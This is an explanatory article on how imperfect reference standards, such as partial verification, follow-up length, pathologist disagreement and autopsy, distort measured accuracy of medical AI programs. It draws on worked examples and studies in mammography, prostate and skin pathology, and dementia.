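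Even when the assumption is true, the corrected estimate is imprecise because it scales up a very small number of cancers. A random sample of 83 cleared people would contain no cancers about 12% of the time, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100%. It would be 89% with one cancer and 73% with three. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% received the reference standard and the test's true AUC was 0.750. The corrected AUC was right on average, but in individual studies it mostly fell between 0.577 and 0.860. That makes it about as imprecise as an estimate from a study of 100 people who all received the reference standard.

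When only some patients receive the reference test, a single result can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. A 2004 study of self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus (HPV) reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but only 122 of its 435 women had the reference examination of the cervix. One woman with a negative swab and a positive examination would have lowered the figure to 70%.

Researchers who expect the problem can plan for it. Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite a cervical cancer study that took biopsies from a random subset of the women in whom visual inspection had found nothing. Because these women were chosen at random, the main assumption holds by design. The subset must still include enough missed cancers to give a stable estimate, and there is no standard formula for its size.

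### A second standard for everyone else

Reweighting fails completely when no one with a negative result can have the reference standard, because there are no verified negative results to represent the rest. This is normal in breast screening, where a biopsy needs a visible lesion. Researchers therefore use pathology for women with a suspicious finding and follow-up for the others, whom they count as healthy if no cancer appears within a set time. In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, funded by the UK National Screening Committee, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) advise this combination for testing software meant to replace a human reader, but add that long follow-up reduces verification bias without completely removing it.

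Suppose that all 830 people whom the program cleared have follow-up instead of biopsy. If only 5 of the 20 missed cancers surface during follow-up, the study records 85 cancers and a sensitivity of 94.1%. The other 15 people count as correct all-clears, so specificity rises slightly, to 90.2%. The radiology review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also warns that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both measures. Follow-up can also make sensitivity look too low. If it lasts long enough to reveal all 20 missed cancers, and 10 other cleared people develop a new cancer in the meantime, the program appears to have missed 30 cancers, and its measured sensitivity drops to 73%.

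The two standards may not detect the same disease. In De Groot and colleagues' example of appendicitis, a pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have recovered on its own, whereas follow-up detects only illness that persists. Follow-up is arguably closer to what a surgeon needs to know, but it would be unethical to withhold surgery from every patient to find out.

A study of the elbow extension test shows how much mixing reference standards can affect measured accuracy. Doctors ask the patient to straighten the injured arm and use the result to rule out a fracture. The plan was to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone those who passed after 7 to 10 days. By accident, 181 patients who passed also had an X-ray, which let de Groot and colleagues estimate what X-rays for everyone would have shown. By their estimate, the chance that a patient who passed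 had no fracture was lower than the original study had reported, and below the 97% needed for the test to be useful. They advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

*Incorporation bias* arises when the program's output is part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. Suppose that doctors see the program's output before diagnosing all 1,000 people, and accept half of its mistakes. Ten of its 20 missed cancers are then recorded as healthy people, and 45 of its 90 false alarms are recorded as cancers. The study reports a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 94.8%, both too high because the diagnoses used to score the program repeat some of its mistakes. Hiding the output from the doctors prevents this, but a milder form of the bias remains if they diagnose from the same images that the program reads.

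### Children with and without a tissue diagnosis

All of these problems can appear in one small dataset. In *A pretreatment multiphasic CT-based decision-support model for differentiating pediatric hepatoblastoma*, Cai and Peng (2026) built a program that uses children's CT scans to tell hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, from focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign liver growth that doctors usually leave alone. The test group had 121 children treated at Beijing Children's Hospital, of whom 70 had a diagnosis from tissue. The other 51 were diagnosed from imaging, symptoms, a blood marker, team discussion and the later course of the illness. Cai and Peng scored the program separately on each of these two subgroups.

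| Measure | Tissue diagnosis | Clinical and imaging diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Children (cancer / benign) | 70 (42 / 28) | 51 (37 / 14) |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.972 (0.934–0.998) | 0.992 (0.971–1.000) |
| Sensitivity for the cancer | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Specificity for the benign growth | 89.3% | 100% |

The children with a tissue diagnosis may well have been the harder cases. When a scan, a blood test and a child's symptoms all point to the same tumour, a team can agree on the diagnosis without taking tissue. Surgeons operate on focal nodular hyperplasia mainly when it causes symptoms or the diagnosis is still uncertain. A study limited to children with a tissue diagnosis would therefore include many of the confusing benign growths and leave out the obvious ones, as the early breast MRI reports did.

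The second group's standard could also have made the program look more accurate than it is. The diagnoses in that group rested partly on characteristic imaging findings, and the program analyzes CT scans for the same kind of pattern. As precautions, Cai and Peng kept the program's output from the clinicians who made the diagnoses and did not give the program the blood marker. They still say they cannot exclude incorporation bias or differential verification bias.

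The difference is slight. The intervals for the AUC overlap, sensitivity is almost the same, and the gap in specificity comes from three benign growths that the program misclassified as cancer. A program that misclassifies 3 in 28 benign growths would still get 14 out of 14 right about one time in five by chance. The children who were hardest to diagnose may be in neither group, because Cai and Peng had already excluded 122 of the 1,485 children they screened for lack of a reliable diagnosis.

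### How long to follow women after a mammogram

Unlike a biopsy, follow-up has a length that researchers must choose. The largest demonstration of how this choice affects results comes from VAI.B, a Swedish platform for testing mammography software. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used it to compare three commercial programs with the two radiologists who originally read each examination. The programs were Lunit INSIGHT MMG (South Korea), Vara (Germany) and MammoScreen (Therapixel, France). The main dataset held 7,790 examinations from 6,028 women with breast cancer and 38,509 from 27,422 women without it, all from screening in three Swedish regions between 2008 and 2019.

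The labels came from Sweden's national breast cancer register. Schurz and colleagues counted an examination as showing cancer if the woman was diagnosed within a set period afterwards, and they tried four periods. The radiologists' specificity was 93%.

| Follow-up after the mammogram | Radiologists' sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% (92.4–94.2) |
| 24 months | 73% (71.6–74.2) |
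| 36 months | 54% (53.1–55.4) |
| 48 months | 33% (32.2–33.7) |

The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, so those decisions were the same in every row. With 12 or 24 months of follow-up, the radiologists outperformed all three programs, which could have matched their sensitivity only by raising many more false alarms. With 36 months, all three programs performed as well as the radiologists.

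Short follow-up favours the radiologists because their own recalls produced the diagnoses. When they recalled a woman with cancer, she had further tests and her cancer was soon registered. A cancer they missed was registered only after it caused symptoms or the next screening found it, and the median gap between screenings was 24 months. The cancers registered within 12 months are therefore mostly the ones the radiologists caught. The programs had no such advantage, since they read the mammograms in retrospect and their flags did not lead to further tests. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, another retrospective study, lists the same two problems as limitations that may favour the human readers.

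This effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 cancers are visible on a set of mammograms. The radiologists find 60. A program finds 45 of those and 25 of the 40 that the radiologists missed, for a total of 70. Only 5 of the 40 missed cancers are diagnosed within a year, and the program had flagged 3 of them. A study with 12 months of follow-up therefore counts 65 cancers and reports a sensitivity of 92% (60 of 65) for the radiologists and 74% (48 of 65) for the program. It counts the other 22 cancers that only the program found as false positives. If all 100 cancers were counted, the sensitivities would be 60% for the radiologists and 70% for the program.

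Longer follow-up also has a drawback, because some of the cancers diagnosed three or four years after a mammogram were too small to see at the time, or did not exist yet. Women with cancer could contribute more than one examination. If screening found a tumour in 2016, the woman's 2014 mammogram counted as a cancer case too under the 36-month rule, and the radiologists had by definition not acted on it. So a sensitivity of 54% does not mean that they overlooked nearly half of the visible tumours.

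Schurz and colleagues call 36 months the shortest period that avoids a bias towards the radiologists, because the programs match the radiologists at that point. This assumes that the two are equally good, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. A better reason for choosing 36 months is that most women have had their next mammogram by then, so there has been a second chance to find many of the cancers missed the first time. Even then, a tumour that radiologists overlook twice counts as healthy tissue. The right period also depends on the country, and Schurz and colleagues say that their effect sizes apply mainly to places that screen every two years.

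Published studies count different sets of cancers, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography software, found six studies that reported error rates or sensitivity and specificity. Two counted only the cancers that screening had detected, one added those that appeared within 12 months, and three added those that appeared within 24. When a study counts only cancers detected at screening, the screening radiologists' joint decision cannot be scored as missing any, because a cancer they miss is not counted. Schurz and colleagues believe that short follow-up also explains why a well-known 2021 review by Freeman and colleagues found 94% of the AI systems it covered less accurate than radiologists. The VAI.B figures make that plausible, but showing it would require rescoring the older studies with longer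 follow-up.

### How the Swedish randomised trial counted missed cancers

A randomised trial avoids part of the problem, because the AI program's results affect which women are recalled. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. In the other, the program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

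No woman with a normal result had a biopsy to check it. The trial counted *interval cancers* as missed. These are cancers that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years for women who had reached their last round. Sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

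| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers counted | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The two sensitivities measure how well radiologists detected cancer with and without the program, so they don't directly measure the program's performance alone. They also exclude every cancer that screening missed and that caused no symptoms before the next round.

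The trial randomly divided the women into two groups of almost equal size, so both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet the trial counted 65 more in the AI group, a gap that chance alone would produce only about one time in fifty. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening, and others may have grown too slowly ever to do harm, but two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these two kinds.

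If the standard group had as many cancers as the AI group, its 262 detections were about 62% of them, and the measured sensitivity of 73.8% is too high. The AI group's 80.5% is probably too high as well, since that group must also have had silent cancers. The difference in measured sensitivity comes mostly from the AI group's extra detections. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

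The rate of interval cancers among all the women screened is a safer comparison, because finding additional slow-growing tumours does not by itself lower it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was not substantially worse by this measure, and did. The 12% reduction is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

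## How reliable is histology as the standard?

Histology comes closer than most standards to showing the disease itself, and researchers often treat it as final. A doctor removes tissue with a needle, punch or scalpel. A laboratory hardens it in formalin, sets it in wax, cuts it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them to make the cells visible. A pathologist examines the slices under a microscope or on a screen and chooses a diagnosis. The diagnosis can be wrong because the sample missed the lesion or the pathologist misread the slide. It can also be partly arbitrary, because many diagnoses depend on a cutoff that experts agreed on within a continuous range of appearances.

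### What the needle misses

A prostate biopsy usually consists of 12 to 18 thin cylinders of tissue, called cores. *Foundation model based prostate cancer segmentation* points out that these contain only a small part of the tumour, whereas a laboratory can slice an entire surgically removed prostate and map all the cancer in it. In *Upgrading and Downgrading of Prostate Cancer from Biopsy to Radical Prostatectomy*, Epstein, Feng and colleagues (2012) compared biopsies with removed glands and found that about 36% of the men whose biopsy had shown only low-grade cancer had a higher grade in the removed gland.

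The effect of biopsy sampling error on measured accuracy depends on what the program analyses. A program that classifies biopsy slides is given the same tissue as the pathologist. If the needle missed the tumour, both will correctly label the slide benign, and the study will count a true negative for a man who has cancer. The study therefore measures how accurately the program classifies slides, but its result overstates how well the program detects cancer in patients.

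When a program that reads MRI scans is tested against biopsy results, any cancer it correctly flags but the biopsy needle missed counts as a false positive, so its measured specificity is too low. If the developers also trained the program on biopsy results, it may learn not to flag the kind of tumour that needles tend to miss, which would raise its measured specificity.

### Disagreement about moles and melanomas

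Pathologists can disagree about the same slide, and moles and melanomas are among the lesions they disagree about most. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 pathologists from ten US states to read slides from 240 skin biopsies. Each read 48 cases, so every slide had 36 to 39 readers. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same cases again without knowing it. The pathologists could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and together they used an average of ten different terms per slide. Elmore and colleagues grouped the terms into five classes by recommended treatment. Three specialists had already read all the slides separately and then agreed on a reference diagnosis for each.

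| Class | Example | Suggested treatment | Agreement with the panel | Agreement between two pathologists | Agreement with own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | None | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Cut out a margin under 5 mm | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole; melanoma confined to the top layer of skin | Margin of 5 to 10 mm | 40% | 45% | 60% |
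| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 10 mm | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | The same, and perhaps further treatment | 72% | 77% | 83% |

The panel's diagnosis determines the class in the first column of percentages, and the pathologist's own first reading determines it in the other two.

Agreement drops sharply in the middle of the range. Pathologists who had put a slide in class II put it there again only about a third of the time. A panel can average out that kind of noise, but practising pathologists were also systematically milder than the specialists. When the panel chose class II, 63% of the readings were class I and only 13% were higher than class II. Elmore and colleagues also tried using the most common diagnosis among all participants, or among those with specialist training, as the reference. Whichever they used, more than 40% of the readings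 in classes II, III and IV disagreed with it.

If invasive melanoma (classes IV and V) is the target condition, the published counts give the participants a pooled sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96% against the panel. A program that copied the panel's diagnoses would therefore score higher than one that copied the participants', even if the participants' diagnoses better predicted who would die of melanoma.

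These slides were harder to diagnose than those pathologists usually see. Elmore and colleagues estimate that in ordinary practice, where about 83% of such biopsies are class I, the panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses overall, but only 26% of class II diagnoses, 35% of class III and 51% of class IV. The participants also had one slide per case and could not ask for further stains or a colleague's opinion. But doctors still disagree when they have more information. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists reviewed 121 skin lesions together with the clinical findings, and the diagnosis changed radically in 25% of them.

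### Breast biopsies and the choice of cut-off

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) used a similar design for breast tissue. In the study, 115 pathologists read 60 biopsies each, for 6,900 readings of 240 cases. They agreed with a three-expert panel on 96% of readings for invasive cancer and 87% for benign tissue. Agreement was 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not broken out of them, and 48% for atypia, a milder abnormality that raises the risk of later cancer. The experts also had trouble with atypia, and their first readings matched the diagnosis they later settled on in only 80% of those cases.

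A two-by-two table needs a single line between positive and negative, and the researchers decide where to draw it. The same 6,900 readings give three quite different results against the panel:

| Target condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 99% |
| DCIS or invasive cancer | 90% | 90% |
| Atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer | 82% | 87% |

The measured error rate also depends on how cases are chosen. The review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports that pathologists misread 0 to 3.2% of benign lesions as DCIS in studies that took cases consecutively, at random or by stratified sampling. In studies of cases sent for a second opinion, the rate was up to 34%.

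Developers train programs on such labels. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes a program built on 240 breast biopsies, with the same four categories. Three experts agreed on the labels over several meetings and webinars. The program learns where those three experts drew the boundary of atypia, and three others might have drawn it elsewhere.

### Boundaries that experts drew

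Some of this disagreement is not error in the usual sense. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The World Health Organization's criteria require at least 10% of marrow cells to be plasma cells from a single clone. Plasma cells range from normal to very abnormal, so two experts can count the same smear differently, and Gitau argues that neither is simply wrong. Counts also vary by chance. If 12% of a patient's marrow cells are plasma cells and a technician counts 200 cells, the result will fall below 10% about one time in six.

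Clearer grading rules may do little to improve agreement between pathologists. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists from the Netherlands, the UK and the USA graded DCIS in 425 women, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.50. Adjusting for their different national guidelines raised kappa only to 0.53.

Gitau concludes that accuracy against such labels measures agreement with a professional standard, which can change. That is persuasive for atypia or a class II mole, but much less so for invasive breast cancer, where 115 pathologists and a panel agreed on 96% of readings.

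### One pathologist for many hospitals

Prostate cancer has no such clear region, even after a pathologist has found it, because treatment depends on the grade. In the Gleason system, pathologists give each of the cancer's two main patterns a number from 3 to 5 according to how disordered the glands look. They add the two numbers and convert the score into a grade from 1 to 5. A score of 3+4 is grade 2 and a score of 4+3 is grade 3, because the first number is for the pattern that takes up more of the tissue. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which more than half of the laboratories differed significantly from the national average in their grading.

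This makes a program's score at a new hospital hard to interpret. If the score drops, the program may be less accurate on that hospital's slides, or the hospital's pathologists may grade differently from those who labelled the training data. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, set out a way to separate these two causes. Under their protocol, they score a program against local pathologists in many cohorts, and one lead pathologist also regrades 41 to 72 slides from each of nine cohorts.

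Suppose the program's kappa against local pathologists is 0.90 at one hospital and 0.75 at another. If its kappa against the lead pathologist is about 0.88 at both hospitals, the drop came from the local standard. If that kappa is also 0.75 at the second hospital, the program has failed to generalise.

The regraded sets are small. If a program agrees with the lead pathologist on 70% of 66 slides, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The lead pathologist also graded all 36,848 slides in the Stockholm cohort, and the protocol assigns most of these to training, so the program will have learned that person's habits, including any mistaken ones. The regraded slides can therefore show whether the program performs equally well in different places, but not whether its grades are right.

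*Foundation Models* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results, covering more than 100,000 biopsy cores from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries. A program trained from start to finish on prostate slides made fewer clinically significant grading errors than two programs built on general-purpose pathology models.

Ji and colleagues then tested the prostate-specific program on 10,366 cores taken from 1,028 Swedish men in 14 regions between 1998 and 2015. A single Italian pathologist had regraded all the cores by modern rules. The program's agreement with those grades was 0.86, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 between regions, and a change of pathologist cannot explain that spread. The prostate-specific program did about as well on the oldest slides as on the newest (0.83 and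 0.87), while the two general-purpose models got steadily worse as the slides got older. Since the same person had graded everything, that decline looks like a real failure to generalise.

Even for the same program, agreement with pathologists varied widely with the choice of cores. On 347 randomly chosen cores that three pathologists had graded, the program's average kappa with them was 0.90. On 548 cancerous cores on which two pathologists had disagreed, it was 0.62. The pathologists' agreement with one another fell about as much, from 0.90–0.94 to 0.57–0.67. Part of the drop may come from leaving out benign cores, which are easy to agree on. In the full dataset, that alone lowered the program's kappa from 0.86 to about 0.70.

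Programs may soon influence the standard as well. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) reports that AI assistance influenced 16.5% of specialists' Gleason grading entries in clinical practice. If researchers later use those grades to measure the same program's accuracy, their results will have incorporation bias, because the program influenced some of the grades.

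### A stricter stain

Immunostaining, which uses antibodies to colour a chosen protein, can settle some doubts about what a cell is. Breast cancer cells contain cytokeratin and the normal white cells of a lymph node do not, so staining a node for cytokeratin makes even a tiny deposit of cancer stand out.

*Diagnostic Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Lymph Node Metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest that used this stain in setting its reference standard. One pathologist spent about 30 hours on the 129 test slides without the stain and still missed about 28% of the individual tumour deposits. If that reading had been the standard, those deposits would have counted as healthy tissue. Eleven pathologists working at a more routine pace had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.99 for the best program.

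Outside such contests, pathologists mostly use immunostains when they are in doubt. In three of the cohorts in Mulliqi and colleagues' protocol, pathologists had used an immunostain to confirm the diagnosis on about 41% of the slides with grade 1 cancer, 21% of those with higher grades and 12% of the benign slides. This is a form of differential verification. A small cancer that nobody suspects is not stained and remains labelled benign.

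### Is the program wrong, or the pathologist?

Small colon polyps are a good test of how to settle disputes with histology. An endoscopist can often tell from a polyp's surface whether it is an adenoma, the kind that can turn into cancer. Once removed, a polyp of 3 mm or less may fall apart or lie too deep in the wax for the slices to reach it, so the pathologist sees only normal bowel lining. Shahidi, Rex and colleagues (2020) studied 644 polyps of this size in *Use of Endoscopic Impression, Artificial Intelligence, and Pathologist Interpretation to Resolve Discrepancies*. The endoscopist and pathologist disagreed about 186 of them. A program that analysed the endoscopic images matched the endoscopist's diagnosis for 168 of these (90%).

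All 168 answers count as mistakes when pathology is the standard. Where the pathologist reported normal lining, the pathology result is probably wrong, because the endoscopist had seen a lump and removed it. Where the pathologist and endoscopist disagree about the type of polyp, the program's agreement with the endoscopist is weaker evidence, because both used the same view of the polyp and may have misread it in the same way. Deeper slices from the same wax block would be better evidence, as would a reading by a second pathologist who did not know the earlier answers.

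Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, arranged a blind rereading of this kind. They tested three grading programs trained on Scandinavian slides on prostate biopsies from Erbil in Iraq. Two Iraqi pathologists had graded 337 of the slides. A program made a marked error if it gave grade 2 or higher to a slide that both pathologists called benign, or called a slide benign that both had graded 2 or higher. The programs made 5, 16 and 7 such errors. A Norwegian pathologist reread the nine slides on which at least two programs had erred. Under the new readings, 4 of the first program's 5 errors on those slides, 8 of the second's 9 and 6 of the third's 7 no longer counted as errors.

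So most of the programs' worst mistakes on the reread slides may have been mistakes in the standard. But the check favored the programs. The Norwegian pathologist works at Stavanger University Hospital, which supplied some of the training slides, and may share the grading habits that the programs learned. Nobody reread the slides on which the programs and the Iraqi pathologists had agreed, though both may have been wrong about some of those slides. Rereading only the disagreements can raise a program's score but never lower it. A fair check would include a random sample of the slides on which they agreed.

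A few disputed slides can change whether a program or a group of pathologists looks more accurate. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, two specialists set the standard for 150 prostate slides. The program identified all 109 slides that they called malignant, while the consensus of 11 other pathologists missed two. Of the 41 benign slides, the program classified 38 correctly and the consensus 39. If the consensus was right that the two disputed slides were benign, both would have perfect sensitivity, and the pathologists would have a specificity of 95%, compared with 88% for the program.

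### Cancers that would never have done harm

Pathologists identify cancer by how cells look, but what matters to a patient is whether it will spread and kill. Some lesions that look like cancer would never have caused symptoms, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. Adamson and Welch argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019) that a program trained on pathologists' labels can become very consistent without getting any better at telling dangerous lesions from harmless ones, and that it could make overdiagnosis worse. Better stains and more careful rereading do not solve this problem. An accuracy study would not reveal it, because the study would count every harmless cancer the program found as a true positive.

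The definition of melanoma seems to have widened. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-evaluated lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called atypical moles. A program that reproduced the old diagnoses exactly would now appear to miss all of those melanomas, so its measured sensitivity would fall even though neither the program nor the lesions had changed. The reclassification doesn't prove that the extra melanomas are harmless, since the later pathologists may have known more.

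Adamson and Welch suggest labelling slides by whether a varied panel of pathologists all call them cancer, all call them benign, or disagree. Gitau similarly favours labels that record how likely each diagnosis is. Both methods would keep information that a majority vote throws away. Neither deals fully with overdiagnosis, because every pathologist on a panel can agree that a harmless lesion is cancer.

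Programs can instead be scored against what happened to the patients. Ji and colleagues did something close to this with 965 of the Swedish men, all of whom had prostate cancer. Compared with men whose cancer the program graded 1, those it graded 3 were about twice as likely to die of the disease, and those with a Gleason score of 5+5 were nearly seven times as likely. The developers had trained the program only on pathologists' grades, so those grades evidently contain information about harm. But the study had no comparable pathologist's grade for each patient, so it could not show whether the program predicted death better than a pathologist would.

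Outcomes are also a poor standard for individual patients. The program found no cancer in 58 of the men, and 18 of them died of prostate cancer. Judged by outcome, it was right about the other 40, even though they also had cancer. Their cancers may have been harmless, or treatment may have cured them. Doctors usually treat what a pathologist calls dangerous, so it is usually unknown what would have happened without treatment. Outcomes are easiest to interpret for lesions that doctors are willing to leave untreated, such as grade 1 prostate cancer, but those are also the cases in which the fewest patients die.

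Archived slides can shorten the wait for patient outcomes, as Ji and colleagues showed by running a new program on slides up to two decades old. But the patients received the treatments available at the time, so a lesion that killed someone diagnosed in 1998 might be curable now.

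## What does autopsy settle that a diagnosis in life does not?

Pathologists seldom see brain tissue from dementia patients until after death, because a brain biopsy is too dangerous for routine diagnosis. Doctors diagnose living patients from symptoms, memory tests and scans, and most dementia classifiers have been trained on those diagnoses. An autopsy shows which diseases were in the brain at death, but it can't show how far they had advanced when the classifier made its prediction, or prove that they caused the symptoms.

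### What the pathologist looks for

Alzheimer's disease leaves plaques of beta-amyloid between the brain's nerve cells and tangles of tau inside them. The pathologist samples a dozen or so regions of the brain, stains thin slices with antibodies to each of these two proteins and grades the deposits. The *CERAD score* describes the density of plaques that contain damaged nerve fibres (none, sparse, moderate or frequent). The *Braak stage* describes how far the tangles have spread, from 0 to VI, and the *Thal phase* describes how far the amyloid has spread.

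Other dementias leave different traces. Lewy body disease, which includes Parkinson's disease, leaves clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein. Vascular dementia leaves scars from strokes, many of them tiny. The protein TDP-43 builds up in some frontotemporal dementias and in LATE, a disease of old age that can look just like Alzheimer's.

These grades become a diagnosis only when someone sets a cut-off. A common rule for Alzheimer's requires moderate or frequent plaques and a Braak stage of at least III.

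### Doctors' diagnoses compared with the brain

Suemoto, Ferretti-Rebustini and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, applied that rule to the brains of 1,092 people who had died in São Paulo. For 287 people with dementia, they also had a clinical diagnosis of its type. Two nurses and two neurologists had diagnosed Alzheimer's, alone or with vascular disease, in 103 of the 132 people whose brains showed it and in 82 of the 155 whose brains did not. The diagnosis was therefore 78% sensitive and 47% specific. (The paper gives the sensitivity as 83%, but only 78% fits its own counts and the overall accuracy of 61% that it reports.)

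Specialists who examine their patients also have low specificity. It is not much higher than the São Paulo panel's, though the panel never met the patients and relied on a 40-minute interview with a relative after the death. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia are more specific*, compared diagnoses with autopsies for 6,363 people with dementia at 39 US research centres. Doctors had diagnosed typical Alzheimer's in 4,557 of them, and 919 of those (20.2%) did not meet the same rule at autopsy. The published predictive values imply a specificity of roughly 55%.

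These errors were much more common when symptoms began at 65 or later (23.8%) than when they began earlier (6.9%). Trudel and colleagues link the errors to other diseases of old age. Among the late-onset patients without Alzheimer's pathology, 98% had strokes or damaged blood vessels, and 31% had LATE. But after adjustment for age and sex, both were even more common in patients who did have Alzheimer's pathology. So finding either in a misdiagnosed patient doesn't show that it caused the error.

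The accuracy of diagnosis in life varies widely between diseases. In *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) checked German hospitals' diagnoses against 455 brains in a Munich brain bank.

| Disease found at autopsy | Brains | Sensitivity of the clinical diagnosis | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | 22 | 100% | 99.8% |
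| Multiple system atrophy | 37 | 83.8% | 98.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 132 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Lewy body disease | 104 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy | 77 | 67.5% | 97.9% |
| Frontotemporal degeneration | 47 | 53.2% | 95.3% |
| Corticobasal degeneration | 20 | 35.0% | 97.7% |

The Munich doctors' specificity for Alzheimer's was almost twice the São Paulo panel's, partly because their comparison group was easier. Most of the Munich patients without Alzheimer's had diseases that disturb movement, such as Parkinson's or Huntington's, which few doctors would mistake for Alzheimer's. Vöglein and colleagues also left out people whose only disease was vascular, the group that the São Paulo panel misdiagnosed most often. And when a patient had received several diagnoses over the years, they counted the patient as correctly diagnosed if any of those diagnoses was right.

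Lewy body disease is much harder to recognise in a clinic that sees mostly memory problems. In *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia*, Goodheart, Brazier and colleagues (2025) studied 8,188 autopsies from US Alzheimer's centres, 1,020 of which had found Lewy bodies in the outer layer of the brain. Doctors had diagnosed Lewy body dementia in 419 of those 1,020 people, a sensitivity of 41%. The specificity was 94%, but autopsy confirmed only 49% of the 857 diagnoses doctors had made. Some of the other 51% may have had Lewy bodies in other parts of the brain, which the study did not count.

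Doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's alone in 483 of the 601 patients whose Lewy body disease they missed. Many of these diagnoses were incomplete rather than wrong, since the patients' average Braak stage was 5. Women made up 46% of the missed patients but only 23% of the correctly diagnosed ones. A program trained on these labels could easily learn to overlook Lewy body disease in women, and testing it against the same kind of labels would not reveal the error.

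### Scans and spinal fluid as substitutes for autopsy

PET scans and spinal fluid tests can detect Alzheimer's proteins in a living person. For amyloid PET, doctors inject a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques, and a scanner records where it collects. Other PET tracers bind to tau. In spinal fluid, one form of amyloid falls and phosphorylated tau rises as deposits build up in the brain. *Identify biological Alzheimer’s disease using a novel nucleic acid–linked protein immunoassay* cites imaging studies in which more than a low level of amyloid on PET, together with tau beyond Braak stage II, corresponded to moderate or severe Alzheimer's changes at autopsy.

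*Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 study by Long and colleagues that followed 720 adults whose cognition was normal when they had amyloid PET, a spinal fluid test or both. Pathologists later examined the brains of 57 of them. The published percentages imply that 20 of the 22 people with a positive test had Alzheimer's pathology, as did 3 of the 35 with a negative one. That gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 94%. Only 23 of the brains had that pathology, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 68% to 95%.

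These tests are a better standard for Alzheimer's pathology than a doctor's opinion. But as Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out, the tests do not detect TDP-43 or Lewy bodies, so a positive scan can't show that Alzheimer's is the patient's only disease.

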